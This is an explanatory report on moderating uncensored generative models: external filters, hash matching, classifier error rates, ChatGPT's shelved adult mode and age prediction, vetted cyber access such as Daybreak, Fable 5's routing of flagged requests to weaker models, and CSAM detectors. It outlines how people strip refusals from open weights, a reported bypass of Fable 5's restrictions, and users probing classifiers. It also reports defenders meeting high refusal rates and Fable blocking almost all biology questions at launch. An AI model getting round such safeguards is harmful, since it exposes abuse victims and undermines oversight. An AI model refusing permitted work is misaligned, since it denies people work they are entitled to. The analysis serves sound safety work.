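# Deploying uncensored generative models with content moderation

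## What is an uncensored model, and what controls can be placed around it?

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large collection of examples and uses them to produce new text, images, audio or video. Most companies that offer one train it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for sexual pictures or for help with a crime. An uncensored model has few or no such built-in limits, though "less-restricted" is more accurate when some remain. A developer who releases such a model can still try to stop illegal or abusive output from outside the model, by using programs to check requests and results and by banning people who break the rules. How well that can work depends on what the developer released, which output it wants to stop, and how one counts failures.

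### How a request becomes a text or an image

More than 100 experts describe how these models are made in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. This produces a base model, which can continue a text or draw a picture but has not been trained in what to decline. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and on people's ratings of its answers. Refusal, in which the model itself declines a request because its developer trained it to, normally comes from this stage.

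The developer then combines the model with other software to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. The model's tendency to refuse requests is trained into its weights, but a filter is a separate program in the system, so someone who copies only the weights does not get the filter.

A text model responds to a user's request (the prompt) by calculating which fragment of text is likely to come next, adding one, and repeating. Many image models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Others build the picture in sequence, much as a text model builds a sentence. OpenAI (2025) describes this as the difference between DALL·E, its earlier diffusion model, and the image generator it later built into ChatGPT.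 With either method, the picture is normally a new file, so a list of known illegal pictures will not contain it.

Who controls the filters depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can see and block requests. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and people who run the model at home decide whether to use a filter.

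### Three things that people call uncensored

Some models were never trained to refuse requests. These include base models straight out of pre-training and models whose developers left safety out of post-training. Calling such a model "uncensored" means only that it refuses nothing, and it may still be bad at some tasks. For example, an image model will draw nudity poorly if its developer removed nudity from the training pictures.

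Other models are uncensored because someone removed their ability to refuse requests. The AI security company 10a Labs uses "uncensored" in this sense, for models whose weights have been changed to remove refusal behaviour, regardless of any external filters. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original models of this type on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. It also reports 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. These are counts of repositories, sorted by a language model, so they measure how much people publish, not the number of distinct models or users.

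People also use "uncensored" for services whose rules permit more. The model behind such a service may keep all its refusal training, adjusted to a looser policy. When OpenAI launched its new image generator in ChatGPT, its head of model behaviour described the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* as a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at real-world harm. That model is at most less restricted, because nothing was removed from it.

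Venice.ai, a commercial service, fits two of these descriptions. It sells access to both mainstream and openly uncensored models, and 10a Labs found that it had commissioned a model with the refusals removed. The three cases pose different moderation problems. If a hosted model never learned to refuse, all moderation has to come from external filters when a request is made. A model stripped of its refusals and run on a private computer may have no external filter at all. A service with looser rules has to enforce them reliably, which can be harder than enforcing stricter but cruder ones.

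### Prohibited material and lawful material

Prohibited material is output that the law or the service bans outright. The two main kinds are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes AI-generated images that sexualise children, and non-consensual intimate imagery, which is sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without their consent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, list both as banned, and the ban on CSAM applies "whether or not any portion is AI generated". The list has no general ban on erotica for adults.

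Adult erotica is one of many kinds of material that are lawful in many places but that many services restrict. In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, already distinguished prohibited content from sensitive content. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the top tier of prohibited content covered only sexual content involving minors, while a lower tier of sensitive content could appear in suitable contexts. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, contrasts this with the company's earlier stance, which ruled out all sexual content.

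No user is entitled to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so a service can filter it very strictly and accept many false alarms. Filters for erotica, by contrast, should depend on the user and the service. A novelist on an adult service should be able to get a scene that a children's homework app should not produce, so a filter that blocks every such scene is too strict for the adult service.

Non-consensual intimate imagery presents another difficulty because the image itself doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Two nude pictures of an adult can look equally ordinary, even though one is prohibited because the person never agreed to it.

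### One request, followed through the controls

Suppose a user of a hosted service uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version. Several controls could stop this, each using different information.

The earliest control acted long before the request, when the developer chose the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can misuse generators trained on images of nudity to make intimate fakes, and counts data filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities. If the developer filtered well, the model may be unable to make a convincing picture. But sorting a huge collection is expensive and error-prone, and whether an item is harmful often depends on context. A model can also combine things it learned separately, so it may be able to produce a forbidden picture even if the developer removed every example of one. Data filtering also can't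 distinguish between users, so it takes the same ability away from a medical illustrator.

The next control is refusal by the model itself. A model that handles text can use the whole conversation to decide, including any earlier messages that reveal the purpose. It can also offer a safe alternative instead of a flat no. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a public account of the product's safety tests, describes a mode trained to turn a harmful request into a safe one and draw that. But the conversation doesn't show whether the colleague agreed, and researchers keep finding ways to get around refusals. In an uncensored model this control is weak or missing by definition, so the other controls have to make up for it.

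An input filter checks the prompt or uploaded image before the model generates anything. Anderson notes in *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4* that people often group input filters with refusal, although a filter is a separate program that a developer can add without changing the model. OpenAI adds to the confusion by calling the policy checks that run before a request reaches its image generator "upstream refusals", although they are input filters by the definitions used so far.

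Input filters use two main techniques. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends a form that still works after the file is resized or compressed. Hash matching can find only files that are already on a list, so it would miss the colleague's holiday photograph. To catch new material, a service needs a classifier, a program that scores how likely content is to belong to a category. The service picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. When Anderson sent OpenAI's moderation tool a question about poisoning someone slowly, the tool scored it 0.58 for violence and did not flag it, so the threshold was evidently higher.

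Classifiers are also specialised. OpenAI warns developers that its general moderation tool does not replace dedicated CSAM detection, and the tool's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

In the example, the wording reveals the user's intent, so a filter that examines the photograph and prompt together has a good chance of blocking the request. A vaguer prompt would give the filter less evidence, because an input filter must judge the image before it is generated. The crude remedy is to ban words. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) reports that the image service Midjourney once blocked terms for the human reproductive system, including "cervix", to prevent sexualised images.

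An output filter checks the finished text or image before the user sees it, so it can catch content that got through because the prompt looked innocent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a monitor that checks everything that goes into the generator and then the final image. A filter that receives only the image cannot tell a real colleague from an invented person and has to estimate age from appearance. Blocking an image at this stage also wastes the computing time used to generate it.

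Account action works on a longer timescale, because an odd request that may mean little on its own means a lot when the same person makes forty like it in a week. Only a control that links requests to users can detect this, so OpenAI asks developers in its guide to attach a stable identifier to each user. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that the company bans anyone who tries to upload or generate CSAM and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, but that some banned users return with new accounts. The company's human experts review a case only after a classifier has flagged it, so they can correct false alarms but don't see users whose requests are never flagged.

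The last control applies to files that have left the service. OpenAI marks its images with C2PA metadata, a record attached to the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark in the picture itself. OpenAI explains on its help pages that metadata can hold more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. If the colleague later finds the picture online, a mark may show that it is artificial and which company's tool made it, but not whether she consented. A missing mark proves nothing about where the picture came from, because people can remove marks and many generators never add them.

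Most of this sequence assumes a hosted model. If the same user downloads open weights, only the effects of the training data and the refusals are included in the file, and the user can try to undo both by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on new examples. The site that offers the weights can still withdraw them. Gahntz recounts that Hugging Face did this in 2022, when it blocked downloads of a language model trained on posts from the message board 4chan. Withdrawal stops new downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing copies.

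### Counting errors

Any filter makes two kinds of mistake. Imagine a service that receives 10,000 requests in a day, of which 100 are for prohibited material.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Allowed | 60 | 9,840 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of prohibited items that the filter catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are prohibited, here 90 of 150, or 60%. Over-blocking means stopping requests or outputs that the rules allow, and here it affects 60 of 9,900 allowed requests, or about 0.6%. If the service lowers the threshold, the filter will usually catch some of the ten prohibited items it missed, but also block more allowed requests.

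Precision also depends on how common prohibited requests are. On a service where only 10 requests in 10,000 are for prohibited material, the same filter catches 9 and wrongly flags about 60, so its precision drops to roughly 13%. If the service banned every flagged user, it would mostly ban innocent people. A filter with high recall on a test set can therefore still make a service miserable to use.

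### What "effective" can mean

In the table, 10 prohibited requests out of 10,000 get through, a failure rate of 0.1% per request. At that rate, a service with ten million requests a day and the same mix of users would let through 10,000 prohibited requests a day. The rate is useful to a company comparing two versions of its filter, but the people in the pictures have more reason to care about the total, which can grow even as the rate improves if the service gets more popular. Nobody can work out either figure for models with open weights, because nobody sees the requests.

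An unsafe-image rate should be reported with the kind of requests used to measure it. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and for one of the two models it tested, 1.09% of those prompts led to an unsafe image being displayed. OpenAI notes that such prompts are not representative of normal traffic, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary use produces unsafe images.

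"Effective" can also mean that none of the most serious material gets out, whatever the average failure rate. Most people would apply this standard to CSAM, but it is very hard to demonstrate. The same tests found 0.00% unsafe images in the extremism category, but the published percentages are consistent with a set of as few as 39 prompts. Even if the true failure rate were several per cent, 39 prompts would fairly often produce no failures. Within the sexual category, the results for images of children are not reported separately.

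OpenAI points out that American law makes it illegal to test a model with CSAM, even simulated. Developers in the United States therefore have to judge their defences against it indirectly, from tests on related material and from what real users attempt.

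## Which ways of releasing a less-restricted model have been tried?

Companies that run less-restricted models on their own computers have tried four main arrangements. These differ in who the users are and whether they expect anyone to notice their requests. Both factors affect what people ask for.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | What the provider allows | What it checks | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
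| Permissive service for everyone | Anyone with an account | Most lawful material, often including erotica | Prompts and results | Every request, linked to an account |
| Adult mode | Users who pass an age check | Erotica, on top of the ordinary service | Age, then prompts and results | Every request, plus evidence of age |
| Vetted access | Professionals whom the provider approves | Specific risky work, such as attacking a system to test it | Identity and purpose, then use | Every request, linked to a known person or organisation |
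| Private service | Anyone, or customers with a contract | Varies | Each request as it passes through, if anything | Requests during processing, little or nothing afterwards |

A company can also pass a risky request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5.

### A permissive service for everyone

The simplest approach is to give everyone who opens an account the same model under the same loose rules. Grok's "spicy" mode, the image site Civitai, and Venice.ai, which offers openly uncensored models, come close to this. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes the sellers of AI-generated adult content as mostly smaller companies that attract less scrutiny.

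Honest users don't have to prove anything or submit documents, but the provider learns almost nothing about them. Its filters have to treat a novelist, a 14-year-old and someone who wants a nude picture of an ex-partner the same way until one of them types something revealing. Preventing harm then depends entirely on how well the filters classify requests and outputs.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI planned to keep its ordinary service restricted and offer adults a less restricted one. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that he was proud the company had resisted temptations such as adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. Two months later he announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the criticism that followed. The investor Mark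 Cuban doubted that OpenAI could reliably keep minors out and predicted that parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the plan to the age limits on R-rated films and said that the company would still forbid content that harms others.

OpenAI first planned to launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In March 2026 it postponed the launch again and gave no new date. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*, a spokesperson said that engineers had "higher priority" work, including changes to the chatbot's intelligence and personality, and that "getting the experience right will take more time". On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. The company told the newspaper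 it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding anything.

Moderation was only one of the reported reasons. According to The Next Web's summary of the newspaper's account, engineers found it harder than expected to make models produce explicit text reliably after earlier training had taught them to avoid it. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced illegal sexual scenarios, which were difficult to filter out. This is relevant to whether outside filters can contain a less-restricted model, because it suggests that one of the best-funded developers struggled to separate lawful erotica from illegal material. But the account doesn't include figures for how often the filters failed or how much lawful text they would have blocked at a stricter setting.

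OpenAI's mental health advisers had a different objection. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the advisers were "furious" when they learned of the decision in January and unanimously opposed it. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and one worry was that it could become a "sexy suicide coach". Better detection of prohibited material would not resolve this objection, because a conversation can follow every content rule and still be bad for the user.

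Some staff asked what erotica had to do with OpenAI's mission. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) also lists the exposure of minors to sexual content among the internal concerns. Investors saw a risk to the company's reputation for what The Next Web quotes as "relatively small upside". Any one of these objections might have stopped the project. Since OpenAI never launched the NSFW mode, nobody knows how well its filters would have worked on real users.

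OpenAI does not seem to have revived the plan. On 6 September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. OpenAI's written rules still leave room for the mode because they have no general ban on adult erotica.

### How age prediction works, and how often it is wrong

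OpenAI did begin to introduce the age check in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account is likely to belong to someone under 18. The model uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and how the user's habits change over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user talks about. All of this evidence is circumstantial, and a teacher who prepares homework every afternoon may have a pattern of use much like a pupil's.

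When the system is unsure, OpenAI treats the user as a minor. An adult can appeal by sending Persona, an outside company, a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. Without this check, the prediction can change at any time, so OpenAI may move an adult who has used the full service for months to the version for teenagers.

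The press has reported two error rates, both from internal sources at OpenAI. Keegan cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure that the system mistook minors for adults 12% of the time. The Next Web reports an overall error rate of about 10%, without separating minors from adults. No separate rate for adults mistaken for minors seems to be public, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults got stuck in teen mode and that some resented having to give up privacy to get out.

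The two figures allow a rough estimate of the missing one, the share of adults treated as minors. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors. If it misjudges 12% of the minors, it treats 1.2 million of them as adults. An overall error rate of 10% means 10 million mistakes, so the other 8.8 million must be adults treated as minors, or just under 10% of all adults. The service would also correctly identify 8.8 million minors, so half the accounts in the teen version would belong to adults. This assumes that both figures come from the same version of the system and a similar mix of users, which may not be true. Still, the 12% error rate is worse than it sounds, because a stricter threshold would keep out some of the 1.2 million minors but send even more adults to the selfie check.

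For an adult mode, the obvious remedy is to require everyone who wants it to pass the stronger check. Reports differ on whether OpenAI intended this. TechRadar wrote that only users verified as over 18 would get the mode, whereas The Next Web described a plan that relied on age prediction instead of hard identity checks. The difference matters because a minor whom the system mistakes for an adult never has to appeal, and so never goes through Persona's check. A mandatory check would catch many of these minors, though not all, because a selfie gives only an estimate of age. It would also require every adult who wanted erotica to show their face or a passport first.

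OpenAI now uses age prediction to restrict minors, not to give adults access to anything new. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens. Accounts move to it automatically if the user gives an age from 13 to 17 or the system predicts one under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The teen version is not supposed to use romantic language, call itself a friend or imply that it has feelings. Missing a minor does less harm under this plan, because that minor gets ordinary ChatGPT instead of an erotic version. But identifying minors correctly helps only if the restricted version works. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested it in the autumn and found that its protections did not work as promised.

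### Vetted access in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, providers have gone further and given selected customers models that refuse very little, because attackers and defenders often need the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code. The request could come from the code's owner, who wants to fix them, or from someone who plans to break in. No classifier can determine the purpose of a request that doesn't reveal it, so OpenAI decided to look at who was asking.

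In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected organisations. Keegan links the restriction to Anthropic's warning that Mythos had rapidly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI responded about a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* contrasts OpenAI's tiered access for defenders who could verify themselves with Anthropic's release to a small group of major companies. Anthropic's approach leaves fewer customers to monitor, but it is unlikely to include small defenders such as a hospital's two-person security team. OpenAI's approach can reach such teams if the company can distinguish them from impostors.

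OpenAI followed in May with *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), and in August it reorganised the scheme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Defenders had been complaining about refusals, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them met high refusal rates from all the leading models. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, gives approved users the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally surround it. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

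OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as requests for ways to bypass a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

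Removing the filters raised the completion rate by half a percentage point, and changing the model's training raised it by another 93. On these requests, the refusals built into GPT-5.6 Sol were enough to stop almost everything without the filters. The filters may still matter for other requests, since OpenAI chose these ones to show what the Red tier unlocks and says the filters do block other kinds of legitimate defensive work. The last row matters most for uncensored models, because once a model completes 95% of such requests, safety depends on who holds the account and what the provider notices.

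OpenAI checks customers' identities, limits them to approved uses, has them sign legal statements and monitors what they do. Since 1 September it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key (a physical device), so a stolen password alone is not enough. The August announcement includes figures on how much more the model will do, but not on how often approved customers misuse it.

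In November OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a narrower group. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that it went first to a handful of Daybreak Red customers, with the rest of that tier to follow over the coming weeks. Researchers had used it to develop working attacks on 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of these were previously unknown. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also describes training meant to keep the model within the scope that the researcher sets, so the model has fewer restrictions but isn't fully uncensored. Google's Fairwind programme is similar. Shao reports that it lets vetted defenders use Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's strongest models, without cybersecurity restrictions.

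### Why identity checks suit professionals better

Part of the explanation is the number of users. A provider can spend an hour checking each member of a 5,000-person programme. Doing the same for 100 million users would take about 50,000 people working full-time for a year, so a mass-market service has to automate the check and accept the resulting errors.

Checking a security researcher's employer, past work and permission to test a certain system also gives the provider real evidence of a lawful purpose, which an age check does not. A man of 40 can pass any age check and then ask for a nude picture of his neighbour, so even a perfect adult mode would still need the same filters against non-consensual intimate imagery. Age checks protect young users from the service but do very little for the people whom adult users may target.

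Professionals also have more reason to cooperate, because they may lose a contract or their reputation if they break the rules, and proving who they are is an ordinary part of their work. Someone who wants to read erotica in private may reasonably find being asked for a passport more intrusive than being refused.

Mass-market providers have little ability to vary access according to who a user is, as an episode in June 2026 showed. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Trump administration ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, after officials heard of a way to bypass some of the model's restrictions. Keegan recounts that the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees, and that the company responded by turning the model off for everyone. Without a record of its users' nationalities, it would have had few other ways to comply quickly.

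Vetting can approve an employee who later turns dishonest, and a skilled amateur with no employer may have trouble qualifying. It suits cases where the legitimate users are few and easy to recognise, as they are for software exploits, but not an erotic story generator, whose legitimate users are many and hard to recognise.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic tried to serve the public and specialists with almost the same model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes Fable 5 as the safeguarded public version of Claude Mythos 5, which remained restricted. Classifiers screened every prompt to Fable 5, and a weaker model usually answered the ones they flagged.

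At the June launch, Anthropic warned that anything related to biology or cybersecurity would go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The rules have since become narrower. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger them. The system then reruns the flagged request on an Opus model. Opus 5 handles biology, and Opus 4.8 still handles cyberattack techniques. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes it back. If the user has turned switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The system blocks a few kinds of request outright, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden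 reasoning. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, to make probing the classifiers in bulk more expensive.

A false alarm does less harm here than under a plain block. A student whose question about cells trips the classifier is switched to a less expert answer instead of getting none, so the provider can set a much lower threshold than users would otherwise tolerate. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic deliberately launched with almost all biology questions blocked from Fable, because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In August the company retrained the classifier, which cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. If the new version still catches everything Anthropic wants it to, then at least that share of the earlier switches involved questions that the company was later willing to let Fable answer. Anthropic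 says that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no recall figure.

Routing works only if users know about it. At first, Anthropic altered its responses to requests that looked like distillation (using one model's answers to train another) without notice, rather than routing them to another model. Researchers objected that this could distort their tests. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised in June and began showing users when it switched models, even though people can probe a visible safeguard more easily.

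*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how Anthropic has since extended a milder form of the same system to its Opus models. Extending it to sexual images would be much harder. Routing a biology question to a weaker model reduces the danger because the danger depends on expertise, and the weaker model has less of it. But a clumsy fake nude can still humiliate the person in it, and an image that sexualises a child is illegal however badly a model draws it. For prohibited material of this kind, the second model would have to refuse too, so routing would give the user the same result as an immediate refusal.

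### Services that keep few or no logs

All these arrangements work only if the provider can see what its users do. Some customers don't want that. A lawyer may have confidential files, a company may have secret source code, and many people would rather not leave a record of their fantasies on someone else's computer.

A provider that promises "no logs" can still filter content, because a hosted model normally has to process requests in readable form. The provider can run input and output filters at that moment and then delete everything. After that, it can't link a customer's requests over time or have a person review a flagged request. If investigators later discover a new way past the filters, the provider can't search old traffic to see who used it. It also can't easily measure how much its filters missed. People who want a guarantee that the provider isn't keeping their requests, rather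 than its promise, can download a model and run it at home.

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers the two Daybreak models with limited data retention. According to a launch announcement on the website of HKU SPACE, a college in Hong Kong, customers do not have to share their data with OpenAI. AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, and software processes it. This protects most confidential work. However, AWS does not keep traffic that the classifiers miss, so the stored record can help correct false alarms but is much less useful for finding missed abuse. Customers can also ask AWS to keep nothing.

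That option is less risky than it sounds for a model that completes 95% of advanced hacking requests, because these customers have already passed Daybreak's vetting. The provider knows who they are, even if it doesn't keep what they wrote. An anonymous service that runs an uncensored model without logs has no record of who its users are or what they wrote, so its only remaining protection is the filter's decision on each request.

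Anthropic, by contrast, required every Fable 5 user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. This gives its staff time to look for patterns across many requests, but it also discouraged some independent testing. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several outside evaluators withheld their private test questions because they did not want Anthropic to have copies.

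## How well do detectors recognise prohibited material?

A service that keeps no logs can stop a prohibited image only when its detector examines the file. Services with fuller records also depend on detectors, because people can't review every picture that millions of users make. How well a detector works depends above all on whether someone has already identified the file. On new CSAM, a classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 caught between about 61% and 90% of test images, depending on the recorded race of the child. For non-consensual intimate imagery, a detector usually can't determine from the picture whether the person shown consented.

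### Matching known files

Hash matching for images normally uses a perceptual hash, a digital fingerprint that changes little when the picture changes little. Ordinary digital fingerprints, like those used to check downloads, change completely when a single pixel changes, so they find only exact copies. To make a perceptual hash, a program shrinks the picture, removes the colour and fine detail, and records the remaining pattern of light and dark as a string of ones and zeros. PDQ, a Meta tool that OpenAI recommends to developers, produces a string of 256 digits.

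To check an upload, the service computes its string and counts the positions in which it differs from each string on a list of known illegal files. Two random strings would differ in about 128 of the 256 positions, while a picture and its compressed copy may differ in only a handful. The service sets a limit, and any pair that differs in fewer positions counts as a match. A higher limit catches more heavily edited copies but also makes a chance match with an innocent picture more likely.

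To recognise known material, a service needs both matching software and a list of known files, and some suppliers offer only one. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) offers companies several lists, including one of AI-generated CSAM. OpenAI compares uploads with files flagged by its own child safety team and with a library vetted by Thorn, a child-safety organisation. If a person has already checked the listed file, a match is much stronger evidence than a program's classification of a picture that nobody has seen before.

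For an image generator, hash matching is mainly useful for checking uploads, where it can stop someone from asking the model to alter a known abusive picture. It catches almost nothing in the model's output, because nearly every generated picture is new. Once reviewers confirm that a generated picture is prohibited, they can add its hash to a shared list, which helps other services catch copies. But the same user can run the same prompt again and get a different picture with a different hash.

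### Scoring new pictures

A trained classifier can assess a file that is not on any list. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial classifier developed with Thorn, describes a system that converts the image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises its visual features, and deletes the original. A classifier then uses the embedding to give each category a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1.

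Training adjusts the classifier using labelled examples until pictures of abuse tend to score high and other pictures tend to score low. The choice of examples is therefore very important, but for CSAM the most informative ones are illegal to possess in most places.

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to detect child abuse images. A developer can work with an organisation that lawfully holds real abuse images and train a detector on them. Or the developer can combine a nudity detector with an age estimator and flag any picture that seems to show a naked child. The combined system needs no illegal training data, but it can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit.

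Combining a nudity detector with an age estimator also compounds their errors, because the system catches an image only if both are right. Suppose the nudity detector catches 95% of the relevant pictures, the age estimator recognises 90% of the children as children, and their errors are independent. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, and the share is lower if abuse that involves no visible nudity is included.

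Tests of the two components suggest that these assumed rates are not too low. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) compares more than 20 automated methods for finding children in images and captions, which a developer might use to remove children from training data. The best method found 94% of the children. At that rate, filtering a collection with a million pictures of children would leave 60,000 of them. Finding a child in an ordinary photograph should also be the easier part of the job.

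Nudity detectors can be less accurate for some groups of people than for others. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined three widely used detectors and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. They also tended to misjudge pictures of people with lighter skin and of younger people. The errors on younger people are a particular problem for a system meant to find CSAM, because those are the pictures it most needs to classify correctly.

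A general moderation tool is no way around the problem. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to its own at all.

### Why most flags can be false

Precision falls as prohibited material gets rarer, and it can be very low on a large image service. Suppose a service handles 10 million images, of which 1,000 are prohibited, and its classifier has 90% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of allowed images. The classifier catches 900 prohibited images but also flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 allowed ones. Only 900 of its 10,899 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%.

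The classifier hasn't malfunctioned. There are about 10,000 allowed images for every prohibited one, so a tiny error rate on the allowed images outweighs a high success rate on the rest. The same classifier would look very different on services with other users:

| Prohibited images per 10 million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% |
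| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

A company can learn very little from another company's precision figure unless their users upload and request similar things. A developer's own test can also be misleading. The test set needs plenty of prohibited images to measure recall, and precision on such a set will normally be much higher than on real traffic.

How much human review a service needs depends on what it does with a flag. An image generator can withhold every flagged picture. In the example, this blocks 9,999 of nearly 10 million allowed pictures, and most people can try again. Banning or reporting a user on the same evidence would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. A sensible service would use a low threshold for withholding a picture and require much stronger evidence, normally including a person's judgment, before banning or reporting anyone.

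At 30 seconds an image, reviewing 10,899 flags takes about 91 hours, or a full working day for more than eleven people. Most of the images they see will be innocent, and some will be private, such as parents' photographs of their children at the beach. The prohibited images can harm the people who review them. To make half the flags correct without losing recall, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009%, or one allowed image in 11,000.

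Reviewers also can't see what the classifier missed. The 100 missed images are scattered among almost 10 million unflagged ones, so a person checking unflagged images at random would have to look at about 100,000 on average to find each one. On its real traffic, a service can measure precision by reviewing flagged images, but it can hardly measure recall.

### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

Companies have used CSAM classifiers for years without publishing much about how well they work. On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its new CSAM image classifier, explaining how it built and tested the model. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free safety software and was a partner in the launch, so it has an interest in praising the card.

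The classifier is free, but only for organisations that OpenAI approves. An applicant must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. The review requirement makes sense because, given the arithmetic above, a company that reported every flagged image automatically could overwhelm investigators with false alarms.

NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on data from past cases, under controlled access, so OpenAI trained it on real abuse material instead of relying on nudity and apparent age. Besides its main score, the classifier gives a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. OpenAI says no other broadly available classifier has such a signal (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026).

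An "AI-generated" label can help an investigator decide which cases may involve a child in immediate danger, but it doesn't settle the matter. Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) notes that some AI-generated material shows entirely synthetic people, while some starts from an innocent photograph of a real child. The label is correct for both kinds, even though the second has a real victim.

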